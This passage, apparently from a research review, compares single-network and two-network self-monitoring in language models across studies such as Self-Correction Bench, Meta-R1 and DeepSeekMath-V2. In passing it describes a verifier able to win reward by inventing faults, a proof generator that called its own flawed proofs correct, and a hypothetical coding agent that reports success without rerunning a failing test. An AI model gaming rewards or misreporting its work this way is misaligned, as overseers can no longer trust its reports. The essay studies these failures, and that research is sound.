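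The sixth task tests control *before* the model answers. A model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Across the 20 models, the share of direct answers correlated only weakly with the withdrawal score ($r = 0.17$). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from $-0.29$ to $0.57$, and Cacioli relies more on individual cases.

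| Model | Withdrawal score | Answered directly | Credit earned on the sixth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 points | 98.6% | 0.910 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 points | 84.7% | 0.803 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9 points | 98.6% | 0.837 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 points | at least 97% | 0.910 |

Cacioli concludes that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers but do not regulate their behaviour in advance, while Haiku 4.5 does both. But the payoffs could also explain why a model rarely asks for help. A correct answer after a hint earned only half credit, so a model should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above one half. Sonnet 4.6 earned 0.910 by answering almost everything directly, so it was right about nine times in ten and may have had good reason to ask for help so rarely. A fairer test of regulation would use questions that the model expects to get wrong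 more often than not.

### The same error in two places

Cacioli, like Cao and colleagues, asked models to judge answers they had already given. The models could read these answers, so they could have judged them as they would judge anyone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat their own answers and other people's alike. Tsui put the same mistake either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the mistake is "The answer is 3."

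Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

The blind spot is the proportional drop in a model's recovery rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a drop from 80% to 20% is a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The test covered trivial questions, school mathematics problems and harder problems with mistakes that language models had made. The models could often correct the same error when it came from the user, so they did not lack the knowledge to do so.

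Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical answer in ordinary collections of example answers contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", whereas examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples from a reasoning collection reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models with full reasoning training had only a small gap, which was sometimes slightly negative. One such model, with 70 billion parameters, recovered from 91.6% of the errors in its own reply to school mathematics problems and 88.9% of those in the user's message.

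Users can turn Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode on and off without changing its weights. When its own reply contained an error, the model reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on.

Tsui also computed the average difference between the hidden states of two smaller models in the two versions. For each model, this gave a direction that represents whether the error is in the user's message or the model's own reply. Shifting the hidden states along this direction, towards the user-message version, made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. The word "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states in this direction, so it seems to trigger corrections in some other way.

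The inserted errors appear in the model's reply, but the model did not generate them. On a question like 1 + 1, it would almost certainly have predicted a different token. Its hidden states just before the error probably contained traces of the right answer, which should have made the mistake easier to catch. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these errors when they were shown in a user's message. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct some of the rest, so the headline figure of 64.5% does not measure how often models overlook their own natural errors.

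The blind spot shows that a model's response to an error depends on where the error appears, but not whether the model has a separate meta-level. A system with only one level could behave this way if its training examples often included corrections of a user but rarely included self-corrections in the middle of a reply. As Tsui acknowledges, the error's position also changes along with its apparent author. A model that has just finished a reply may stop, whereas it has to respond to a user. Treating errors the same in both places would not count against a meta-level either, because a good checker should catch the same mistake wherever it appears.

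If a model caught *more* errors in its own work than in identical text from someone else, it might be using information from its own processing. The negative gaps in reasoning models suggest this, but they are small, and training to continue after a mistake could explain them. A cleaner test would keep a model's own written step the same, alter only the hidden states behind it, and measure whether the model became more likely to correct the step. Bertolazzi and colleagues came close to this test. They moved information about a sum from a high layer to a low one, and their models caught more errors, but those models were checking solutions they had not written.

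## One network in both roles compared with two networks

Language models often leave errors in their own replies that they would correct in a user's message, so it seems natural to have a second network check their replies. Some researchers have done this, while others have trained one network to both do the work and grade it.

### A small model that supervises a larger one

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meta-R1* that reasoning models lack a dedicated meta-level. Following Nelson and Narens, they added one, using a second language model. The solver is a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters, and the meta-level is a Qwen model with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning.

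Before the solver starts, the meta-level lists the problem's given information, goal and constraints. It also rates the problem as easy, medium or difficult. The rating determines the solver's reasoning style and how much it may write.

While the solver works, a program splits its text into chunks of five paragraphs and counts certain words and symbols. Equals signs and words such as "let" and "therefore" prompt the meta-level to check for factual errors, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" prompt it to check for errors of method. The thresholds are 0.6% and 0.3% of the tokens, so three equals signs or two uses of "wait" are enough in a chunk of 400 tokens. The meta-level also runs a check when more than five chunks have passed without one. It reads the latest chunk and its own summary of the problem, looking for miscalculations, contradictions, broken constraints and loops. If it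 finds a fault, the program inserts the meta-level's advice into the solver's chain of thought by setting the probability of each token of the advice to 1.

The program stops the solver when its budget runs out, after 40 chunks on a difficult problem or 30 on a medium one. It inserts a sentence saying that the solver has finished thinking, and the solver then gives its best answer. The meta-level therefore influences this cut-off through its initial rating, not through information it receives while the solver works. Ordinary program code supplies much of the control, as it does in Cao and colleagues' harness.

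The solver still does some of its own monitoring. Words like "wait" and "double-check" are often its own expressions of doubt, and they help determine when the meta-level checks the solver's text. In one example from the meta-level's instructions, a solver catches its own arithmetic error, and the correct response is to approve the passage.

Dong and colleagues tested the system on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (competition problems) and AIME 2024 (a harder competition). The table gives averages over the three. Soft Thinking is a rival method that uses only one model.

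| Solver | Arrangement | Correct answers | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | Alone | 84.0% | 5,691 |
| 14 billion | With 1.5-billion meta-level | 85.7% | 3,831 |
| 14 billion | With 3-billion meta-level | 87.0% | 3,941 |
| 32 billion | Alone | 87.4% | 4,588 |
| 32 billion | With 1.5-billion meta-level | 88.2% | 3,302 |
| 32 billion | With 3-billion meta-level | 89.5% | 3,478 |
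| 32 billion | Soft Thinking | 89.2% | 3,593 |

The meta-level raised accuracy by one to three points and shortened the text by 24–33%. The headline gain of 27.3% is the relative improvement on AIME of the smaller solver with a meta-level, which scored 70.0%, over a version trained to write briefly, which scored 55.0%. The same solver scored 64.4% without help.

These comparisons did not hold total computation equal. Dong and colleagues count tokens, which take far less computation in a small model than in a large one, and they do not say whether the count includes the meta-level's text. The meta-level also reads a long prompt with worked examples at every check.

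More importantly, they did not test the solver as its own meta-level, with the same prompts, budgets and interruptions. When they removed the checks during solving, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH500, so the checks probably helped a little. But a second copy of the solver might have helped as much. Enlarging the meta-level from 3 to 14 billion parameters added only 0.1 points for the smaller solver.

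### One network that proves and grades

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, took the opposite approach with *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model that writes mathematical proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A proof may have no final answer to check against an answer key, and a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. The team therefore trained a verifier first. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict its score, and its reward was higher the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

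A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second check, called meta-verification. They trained another model to judge whether the faults in the verifier's report were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so an independent judge might have found a smaller one.

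The loophole also matters outside DeepSeek's training. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested whether models reject flawed proofs, and whether they do so for the right reasons. The average rejection rate was 12.3 points lower under the second standard, which shows that a model can correctly reject a proof without having found the error.

Shao and colleagues then trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could fix those flaws once the verifier had pointed them out. The generator began training as a copy of the verifier, so its favorable assessments probably resulted from what training had rewarded rather than an inability to judge proofs.

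They responded by changing the reward. The generator now had to follow each proof with an analysis of it, and its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m,$$

provided that it used the required format. Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gave itself, and $m$ is the meta-verification score of its analysis. The table shows the most it could earn, which requires $m = 1$.

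| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The training rewarded the generator more for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and most for fixing it. After this training, Shao and colleagues had the generator attempt each problem in a set of olympiad problems 32 separate times. The verifier scored the proofs that the generator rated highest above the generator's average proof.

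The finished system uses one network for both roles. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem, assessed each one 64 times, and revised the best using its own criticisms. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. A single network can therefore assess its own proofs well enough to improve them, although it learned to do so from a separate verifier. Shao and colleagues did not compare it with two specialised networks of the same size.

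### A 2026 successor with three versions of one model

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) largely adopts DeepSeek's reward but drops the part for self-analysis. The system uses three versions of one Nvidia model: the original release, a version with further reinforcement learning, and a version fine-tuned on examples of proving and checking. All three write and revise proofs, and the last two also check them. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

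On a development set of 30 problems, worth 210 points, the best single version scored 180 when it wrote, checked and revised its own proofs. The full system scored 188, but Moshkov and colleagues note that the two used different amounts of computation.

They also tested the checking separately on 300 proofs. A proof passed only if it got full marks in every judgment, and a jury of three other companies' models decided which proofs were correct.

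| Checker | Judgments per proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Original and fine-tuned versions | 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement-learning and fine-tuned versions | 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The fine-tuned version alone accepted eight wrong proofs. Adding the original version removed two of these errors, while adding the reinforcement-learning version removed six. Both pairs made 16 judgments, so the difference came from which version was added. The numbers are small, though, and the pair with the reinforcement-learning version also rejected more of the correct proofs.

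Separate networks can still make the same mistakes. At the Olympiad, the system's own checkers and the outside jury both gave it about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The whole difference came from two problems, on which the official graders gave its proofs one point each out of seven. The jury consisted of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so even networks from different developers seem to have slightly overrated the same proofs.

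### What sharing weights costs and gains

Small models may lack the capacity for both roles. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models to write programs and to predict what programs would output, so that they could choose among their own solutions. At 7 billion parameters, two specialised copies of the same base model did better than one model in both roles. This is close to a direct test of whether separate weights help, because the copies had the same origin and size. But together the two copies have twice as many weights as the single model, and the result may not hold for larger models.

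Sharing weights can also help. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. The models trained only to judge improved at solving about as much as the models trained to solve.

| Model size | Correct after training to solve | Correct after training to judge | Tokens after training to solve | Tokens after training to judge |
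|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training to solve problems helped judging much less. When the models judged another model's solutions, this training left the smallest model's judgments almost unchanged, made the middle one's worse by 4.6 points and improved the largest one's by 4.4. Skill at solving, the object-level task, therefore does not reliably make a model better at judging. A developer who trained a separate network to judge solutions would also lose the improvement in solving that comes from learning to judge.

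### Whether a different network catches more errors

A checker is useful if the answers it accepts are more often correct than the solver's answers in general. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures this as

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct}).$$

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker shares the solver's blind spots and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain drops to 9 points.

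Across nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. This seems to favour separation, but a further check by the same model may add little because the model has already caught the errors it can catch while writing its solution. Models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for older families.

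Differences in checker strength can also confound comparisons between self-checks and checks by another model. In *PROVE* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, GPT-5.4's checks separated right from wrong answers better than the answering models' own checks did, scoring 0.82 against 0.73 on the ranking measure that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used for their probes. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 when it checked itself, while the other models scored only about 0.65. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from using a better checker, but probably not all of it, since every model did worst when checking its own answers.

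Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers of 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced and that contained 150 planted errors. Reviews by a fresh session of Opus and by GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly in overall performance, though they found partly different errors. One review by each model found 56.7% of the errors, while two Opus reviews found 42.7%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit could come from GPT-5.4's ability and not from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, did no better than Opus. Song matched the number of reviews but not the amount of computation, and the records of the Opus reviews are transcriptions without the raw output.

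### Two recursive puzzle solvers

A more tightly controlled comparison of one network with two concerns levels of processing rather than monitoring. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a small, brain-inspired network with two modules. The low-level module updates its state at every step, while the high-level module updates less often and guides it. The model passes its state through the modules repeatedly, then produces its answer from the high-level state.

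Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with one network, the Tiny Recursive Model. It keeps two states, a proposed answer $y$ and a working state $z$. Given a puzzle $x$, the network $f$ repeats the update on the left six times and then makes the one on the right:

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z), \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z).$$

The same weights do both jobs, and whether the input includes $x$ indicates which one to do. The accuracies below are for a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles.

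| Model | Networks | States | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 2 | 2 | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model with separate networks | 2 | 2 | 82.4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 1 | 2 | 87.4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model with one state | 1 | 1 | 71.9% |

The informative comparison is between the second and third rows, because the original model differs from the others in training and depth. Between those two rows, sharing one network halved the number of weights and raised accuracy by five points. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the success of smaller networks to the training set of only 1,000 puzzles, which larger networks tend to memorise.

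Merging the two states hurt performance, but later work suggests that separate states are optional. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) gave a network one state in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and read the answer only from the slow ones. It solved 91.2% of the puzzles at the end of training, compared with 88.3% for their best version of the Tiny Recursive Model. Without the averaging that slows those numbers, accuracy fell to 55.0%. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports similar performance after removing the original model's high-level module and enlarging the low-level one.

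The high level in these models contains a proposed solution to the puzzle, not information about how the low level is working, so it is not a meta-level. The part closest to monitoring is an extra output that predicts whether the current answer is correct. During training, this output determines when the model moves on to another puzzle. During testing, the models run for 16 rounds regardless of the prediction, so the output is another case of Nelson and Narens's spy.

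### A proposal to monitor before answering

Generate-then-verify systems usually start checking only after they have written something. Oh and Gobet argue that this is too late, citing evidence that models that begin badly lose about 20% of their accuracy and seldom recover. Their monitor-generate-verify proposal adds an earlier step, based on the psychologist John Flavell's theory of metacognition and on Nelson and Narens. The system first retrieves information about its own abilities, the task and the available strategies, and estimates how hard the task will be. It then chooses a strategy, carries it out, evaluates the result and updates its stored information for the next cycle.

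Oh and Gobet published the proposal without experiments. Their algorithms specify the steps and the information that passes between them, but one network could carry out all the steps, or several could share them. Dong and colleagues provided a rough test of the idea when they removed the planning stage from Meta-R1. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH500, but the model's output grew by 42% and 14%, respectively. On problems that the solver usually gets right, early monitoring seems to shorten the output more than it prevents errors.

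One network can also learn to adjust how much it reasons. Oh and Gobet describe work by De Sabbata and others, who rewarded a model for reasoning that made the correct answer more likely and penalized it for every token. The model learned to write more on hard problems than on easy ones.

### Useful and necessary separation

A clean test of whether a separate network improves results would compare two equally skilled checkers that have the same information and computation and differ only in whether they share the solver's weights. None of the experiments above meets all of these conditions. Together they suggest that a checker often catches more errors when its weaknesses differ from the solver's, though this advantage can disappear if the checker is less capable.

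If two networks outperform one, that does not show that self-monitoring requires a second network. The single network could still be monitoring itself imperfectly, and Nelson and Narens's framework allows monitoring to be inaccurate. Similarly, a professional proofreader may find more mistakes in a manuscript than its writer does, but this does not show that the writer cannot proofread. If the single network does better, that does not prove that it monitors itself, since it might solve the problems better the first time.

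If a single network met the framework's requirements, a second would be unnecessary for self-monitoring, even if a pair scored better. A developer could therefore accept that one network can monitor itself and still have good reason to add a second to improve accuracy. Adding a second network does not guarantee monitoring or control, however, and whether the pair counts as one "self" depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

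## Judging particular systems against the requirements

Language models check their work in a few typical arrangements. The four below run from the least separation to the most.

- A single forward pass: the network runs once through its layers, and the software picks one token.
- One chain of thought: a reasoning model solves a problem and checks its steps in the same text.
- A fresh context: software gives the work to the same weights in a new session, without the reasoning that led to it.
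- Two networks: a different network reads the solver's work, as in Meta-R1.

The table shows how well each arrangement meets the numbered requirements of the monitoring-and-control framework. "Yes" means that at least one system of that kind meets the requirement. "Loosely" means that the meta-level acts before the task is over, but not at the same instant as the object level. A model is "minimal" if the meta-level's state varies with the object level's condition and affects control, but does not simulate how the object level works. The table omits requirement 6 because it adds no separate test.

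| Requirement | Single forward pass | One chain of thought | Same weights, fresh context | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two levels | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Monitoring | Of earlier layers only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Control | Of later layers only | Yes, but often weak | Yes, if the solver gets the criticism | Yes, if the solver gets the criticism |
| 4. A model | Not shown | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
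| 5. Asymmetry | Yes | Yes, but disputed | Yes, unless each reviews the other | Yes, unless each reviews the other |
| 7. Simultaneity | Loosely | Loosely | Loosely, if revision follows | Possible in full |
| 8. Control of the mechanism | Not shown | Sometimes, but disputed | Sometimes, but disputed | Sometimes, but disputed |

### Why one forward pass is not enough

A single pass cannot check the token it leads to, because the software chooses that token after the pass ends. In the multiplication of 17 by 24, the pass that led to "58" ended before the software chose "58". A pass can represent uncertainty by spreading probability over several tokens, but judging the chosen token to be wrong takes at least one more pass.

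Later layers can still read what earlier layers computed. Suppose layer 10 favours a digit and layer 15 detects that the digit may be wrong. The layers above could then make that digit less likely, which would be a limited kind of control. But layer 15 cannot change what layer 10 did or trigger another attempt, because the number of layers is fixed.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that models can report on their internal states in very short answers. It adapted the neurofeedback method of Ji-An and colleagues. Models saw labelled examples and then had to score their own internal activity with a single whole number. When the researchers altered the internal state, the reported number often shifted. The report therefore depended on the state, but any other judgment that used the same information would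 too, so the result does not establish that one part of the network was monitoring another.

### Whether one passage can be above another

In a chain of thought, the same network writes both an error and its correction, in the same language and the same text. One could object that the two passages are like Nelson and Narens's department chairmen, neither of whom is above the other. The second calculation of 17 × 4 would then check the first from the same level rather than from a meta-level.

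The usual reply is that levels are relational, which a longer version of the invented example makes clearer:

> 17 × 4 = 58. Wait, 10 × 4 and 7 × 4 make 68, so 58 is wrong. Was that check right? 40 + 28 is 68, so yes.

The sentence beginning with "Wait" is about the calculation before it, and the question that follows is about that sentence. A passage can therefore monitor an earlier one, and a later passage can monitor it. The chairmen differ because each has information about the other. Two passages cannot each have information about the other, since attention heads use only the current and earlier positions. The hidden states behind "58" contain no information about a check that the model has not yet written.

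To be at a higher level than an earlier passage, a later passage must carry information about it, not just come after it. A second calculation done independently of the first would not be at a higher level. A researcher could test this by changing "58" to "68" in the text and seeing whether the model still rejects the earlier figure. If training had merely made "Wait" a likely word at that point, the model might write it whichever number appeared.

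The check can control the object level even though it cannot alter the hidden states behind "58", because the levels in the framework are processes. The object level here is the work of solving the problem, which began before the check and resumes after it, and the check affects how it resumes. If the object level were only the stretch of text containing "58", the check could monitor it but not control it.

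When the solving resumes, the model might reject the check and write "No, 58 was right after all." Solving and checking would then each have assessed the other, much as the chairmen do. On the relational view, the rejection is a new step that monitors the check, so each judgment is still about something earlier. But by the same reasoning, two networks that criticise each other in turn would also meet the asymmetry requirement, provided that each criticism is about the previous one. The requirement then excludes fewer arrangements than the example of the chairmen suggests. This is a real drawback of the relational view, although the 1994 chapter already describes levels as relative and their boundary as fuzzy.

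A model may also write "I'll check this at the end", which represents the check before it happens. This planning is naturally part of the meta-level, as it is when students make similar plans while they study, so it need not give the object level a model of the meta-level.

### Whether written criticism is only input

The 1994 chapter requires control to change the object level's mechanism, so opening a furnace's damper counts as control but adding fuel does not. A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, and a criticism such as "58 is wrong" only adds tokens to the text they process next. The criticism therefore seems more like adding fuel.

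This objection treats the weights as the whole mechanism, but the weights alone do not determine how a transformer handles a piece of text. How strongly one position attends to another depends on the hidden states at both, so earlier text changes what the network does with later text. If the model writes, "I keep losing the carried digit, so I'll write out every carry," it may work through the next multiplication in different steps, although its weights are the same. It would then be treating the same material differently, which is a reasonable test of whether the mechanism has changed. The sentence "17 × 4 is 68" would probably fail this test, because it supplies a number but no new way of multiplying.

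The reply could apply too broadly, since every token, including those in the original question, has some effect on how the network processes later tokens. A stricter version would require a change of method that lasts beyond the step that prompted it. Researchers could test for such a change by giving the model a new multiplication problem with and without the criticism in its context.

The 1994 condition may also be too strong for people. In the 1990 chapter, Nelson and Narens assume that a memory search is automatic once it begins. People direct it by setting up cues, for example by going through the alphabet to find the first letter of a forgotten name. A cue is an input to a process that then runs as usual, so the condition would exclude one of the chapter's own examples of self-direction. The chapter also describes a self-monitoring system as using its introspections "as input to alter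 the system's behavior". A change in the state of the object-level process satisfies the chapter's definition of control, and "58 is wrong" can cause such a change.

Adding a second network does not answer the objection that text in the chain of thought is only input for the solver's later steps. The meta-level in Dong and colleagues' Meta-R1 gives advice by having a program insert sentences into the solver's chain of thought. If the objection holds for text the solver writes itself, it also holds for these sentences. A second network would have an advantage here only if it changed the solver's weights or hidden states directly.

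A system without a separate meta-level can satisfy even the strong condition. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for each item. When its instructor asks it to do better, the robot recalls what it did and finds that it keeps closing a door it is about to open again. It then learns not to close the door while items remain. The robot uses the same memories and reasoning processes for this analysis as for the original task, and the analysis changes how it does the task from then on.

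### Whether the levels must run together

A reasoning model alternates between solving and checking, whereas the 1994 chapter describes two levels that operate simultaneously. A chain of thought still meets the looser version of the simultaneity condition, because the model can change course after any token during the task.

Laird and colleagues defend an arrangement in which the levels take turns. They work with the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of human-like minds that draws on several computer models of thinking. They contrast their unified design with a hierarchical one, which they associate with Nelson and Narens, where special modules monitor cognition and run in parallel with it. In the unified design, a single cycle of reasoning handles both cognition and its monitoring. At each step, the system selects one action based on the contents of its working memory. The reasoning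 is metacognitive if working memory contains information about the system's own thinking, and the system can switch rapidly between this and ordinary reasoning. They class MIDCA as hierarchical, although its levels also take turns.

Their example from the word game Wordle shows how brief the switch can be. An agent searching for a five-letter word retrieves "tripe". The word is uncommon but seems very familiar, so the agent infers that it was probably the answer to an earlier puzzle, discards it, and resumes searching. The search pauses during this inference, but the inference still determines what the agent does next.

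A transformer might monitor some of its work while doing it, because the attention heads within a layer run in parallel. One pass could continue a calculation and also register how well an earlier step went. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used probes to find some information about an answer's correctness before the model had written the answer, although this does not show that the model used that information.

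The objection is stronger when a critic receives finished work. If a model reviews a completed program and reports only to the user, no object-level process is still running for it to control. But if the solver then revises the program, the task continues and the system meets the looser condition.

### What a fresh context changes

A critic in a fresh context has none of the solver's hidden states or written reasoning, so in Mill's terms it knows the work only by its results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether reviewing in a fresh context helps. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed code and writing with planted errors, the same material Song later used to compare different models. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real.

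| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the work | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

Only the second review in the original session did significantly worse than the review in a fresh session given only the work. A fresh session may therefore be better than a second review in the original one, but Song did not establish that it is better than a single self-review. The reviews also differed in language, which could have affected the comparison between the top and bottom rows.

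These figures measure only monitoring, because the experiment did not test whether the reviews improved the work. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to a complete loop, since it uses one set of weights to write proofs, criticise them and revise them using the criticisms.

One requirement is that the meta-level contain a model of the object level, which Nelson and Narens suggest might be a mental simulation. Because the critic and the solver share weights, the critic can simulate the solver very closely, but a perfect simulation would reproduce the solver's slip. The critic can instead recognise the slip by working out the answer itself and comparing it with the solver's. Since this doesn't require simulating the solver, the table lists this arrangement as having only a minimal model.

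The chain of thought in Lee and colleagues' CountDown model also qualifies as a minimal model, because the verdict on each attempt affected whether the search stopped. The use of earlier hidden states in Lindsey's experiments would be a richer kind of self-knowledge, but it did not involve catching mistakes.

A different network may contribute more new information. In the later comparison of reviewers, Song found that the errors caught by separate reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model did both, and by 37–46% when different models did. The framework requires that the information reach the solver and depend on how the solver is doing, but it does not require this kind of independence. A second network that prompted the solver to recheck every answer would exercise control without monitoring, which Cacioli describes as applying a blanket policy.

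### Three positions on self-monitoring

Researchers disagree about both how models behave and what the requirements mean. The table summarises three positions and the verdicts that follow from them. "Connected" means the solver receives the results of the check and can act on them.

| Position | Main requirement at issue | One chain of thought | Same weights, fresh context | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
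| A separate meta-level is necessary | 1. Two levels | No | Disputed | Yes, if connected |
| A separate role is enough | 1, read together with 6 | Yes, if the check affects later work | Yes, if connected | Yes, if connected |
| Present models do not monitor themselves | 3. Control | No | No | Only if something outside the models supplies the control |

A single forward pass does not qualify on any of them, because nobody has shown that it meets the requirements for control and a model.

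#### A separate meta-level is necessary

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) consider agents, meaning language models that work in a loop with tools, memory, planning and a procedure for deciding what to do next. They argue that monitoring an agent's whole run requires a meta-level above this loop, with a monitor that follows progress and a controller that intervenes. They say existing self-reflection methods usually revise one answer and leave the rest of the run unregulated.

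One example is a coding agent that has to fix a failing test. It changes a comparison in the code, runs the test and gets a different failure. It then edits the file again, accidentally restores the original mistake, and reports success without rerunning the test. Each step might look reasonable in isolation, so the example is a good argument for monitoring the whole run. But it does not show that this requires a separate layer, because the same agent could have compared its edits and rerun the test before reporting success.

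Upreti and colleagues also weaken the requirement. They score monitoring from observable behaviour, whatever the system's internal design, and concede that a purely neural agent could in principle satisfy their criteria. They rate monitoring as low for a single call to a model, for an agent that alternates reasoning with actions, and for one with memory and planning, but they present these ratings as illustrative estimates. A single call differs from a single forward pass, since a model normally makes many passes to answer one question.

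Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, object more directly to shared weights. They argue that human monitoring is at least partly distinct from the process it monitors, whereas a language model uses the same parameters to produce an answer and to criticize it. The model therefore has the same blind spots in both tasks. It may overlook an early error, which then spreads through later steps, and further reflection may make it more confident in a wrong answer.

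This is a reasonable explanation of unreliable checking, but it does not establish that no checking takes place. Han and colleagues' paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. They want at least one stage of the process to depend on a signal from outside the model, such as the result of running a program, which is different from adding a second network. Two networks that only assessed each other's output might not meet this requirement.

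A critic that uses the writer's weights in a fresh context could meet Upreti and colleagues' condition if it ran as a separate call that monitored the loop and intervened in it. It would not satisfy Han and colleagues, because it would still have the writer's parameters and blind spots.

#### A separate role is enough

Laird and colleagues' unified design does not structurally separate reasoning from reasoning about reasoning. Proust's functional definition of metacognition supports a similar view on philosophical grounds.

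*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance in Generative AI* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) applies a functional definition to language models. Under this definition, a system is metacognitive if it uses information about its own states, outputs and progress to manage what it generates next. Separate modules are one way to do this, but a model can also write out intermediate reasoning for inspection or revise an earlier output.

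Their definition is broad, but it excludes some systems. Monitoring counts only if its result is available for evaluation or control, so a signal of correctness that only a researcher's probe can use would not qualify. Repeated revision does not qualify either unless each round changes the system's estimate of what it still has to do, because otherwise the model is just producing another sample.

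*Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* (2026) applies the role reading to a working system. The model drafts an answer, lists the information it would need to justify it, and rewrites the draft with more evidence in a second pass. The paper uses "self-reflection" only for this monitoring and the action that follows, and attributes it to the system as a whole, without claiming that the model has an inner faculty for it. Cao and colleagues divide the levels similarly. In their harness, attempts to solve a problem are the object level, while the model's ratings of itself and the learned rule that uses them are the meta-level. The same network therefore operates at both levels.

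A role still needs some supporting machinery. Laird and colleagues add to the Common Model reports on the current state of each module, a memory of past reasoning, and a way to represent hypothetical situations without confusing them with the real one. A reasoning model has rough counterparts in its hidden states, the text it has already written, and passages that begin with words like "suppose". But a model may have this information without using it, so on this position, judging a particular model requires experiments that change the information and measure what the model does next.

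#### Present models do not monitor themselves

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) reach a negative verdict without requiring any particular mechanism. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer, and could not copy a published item from the test. The models then explained why their rejected questions had failed, wrote advice for themselves and tried again.

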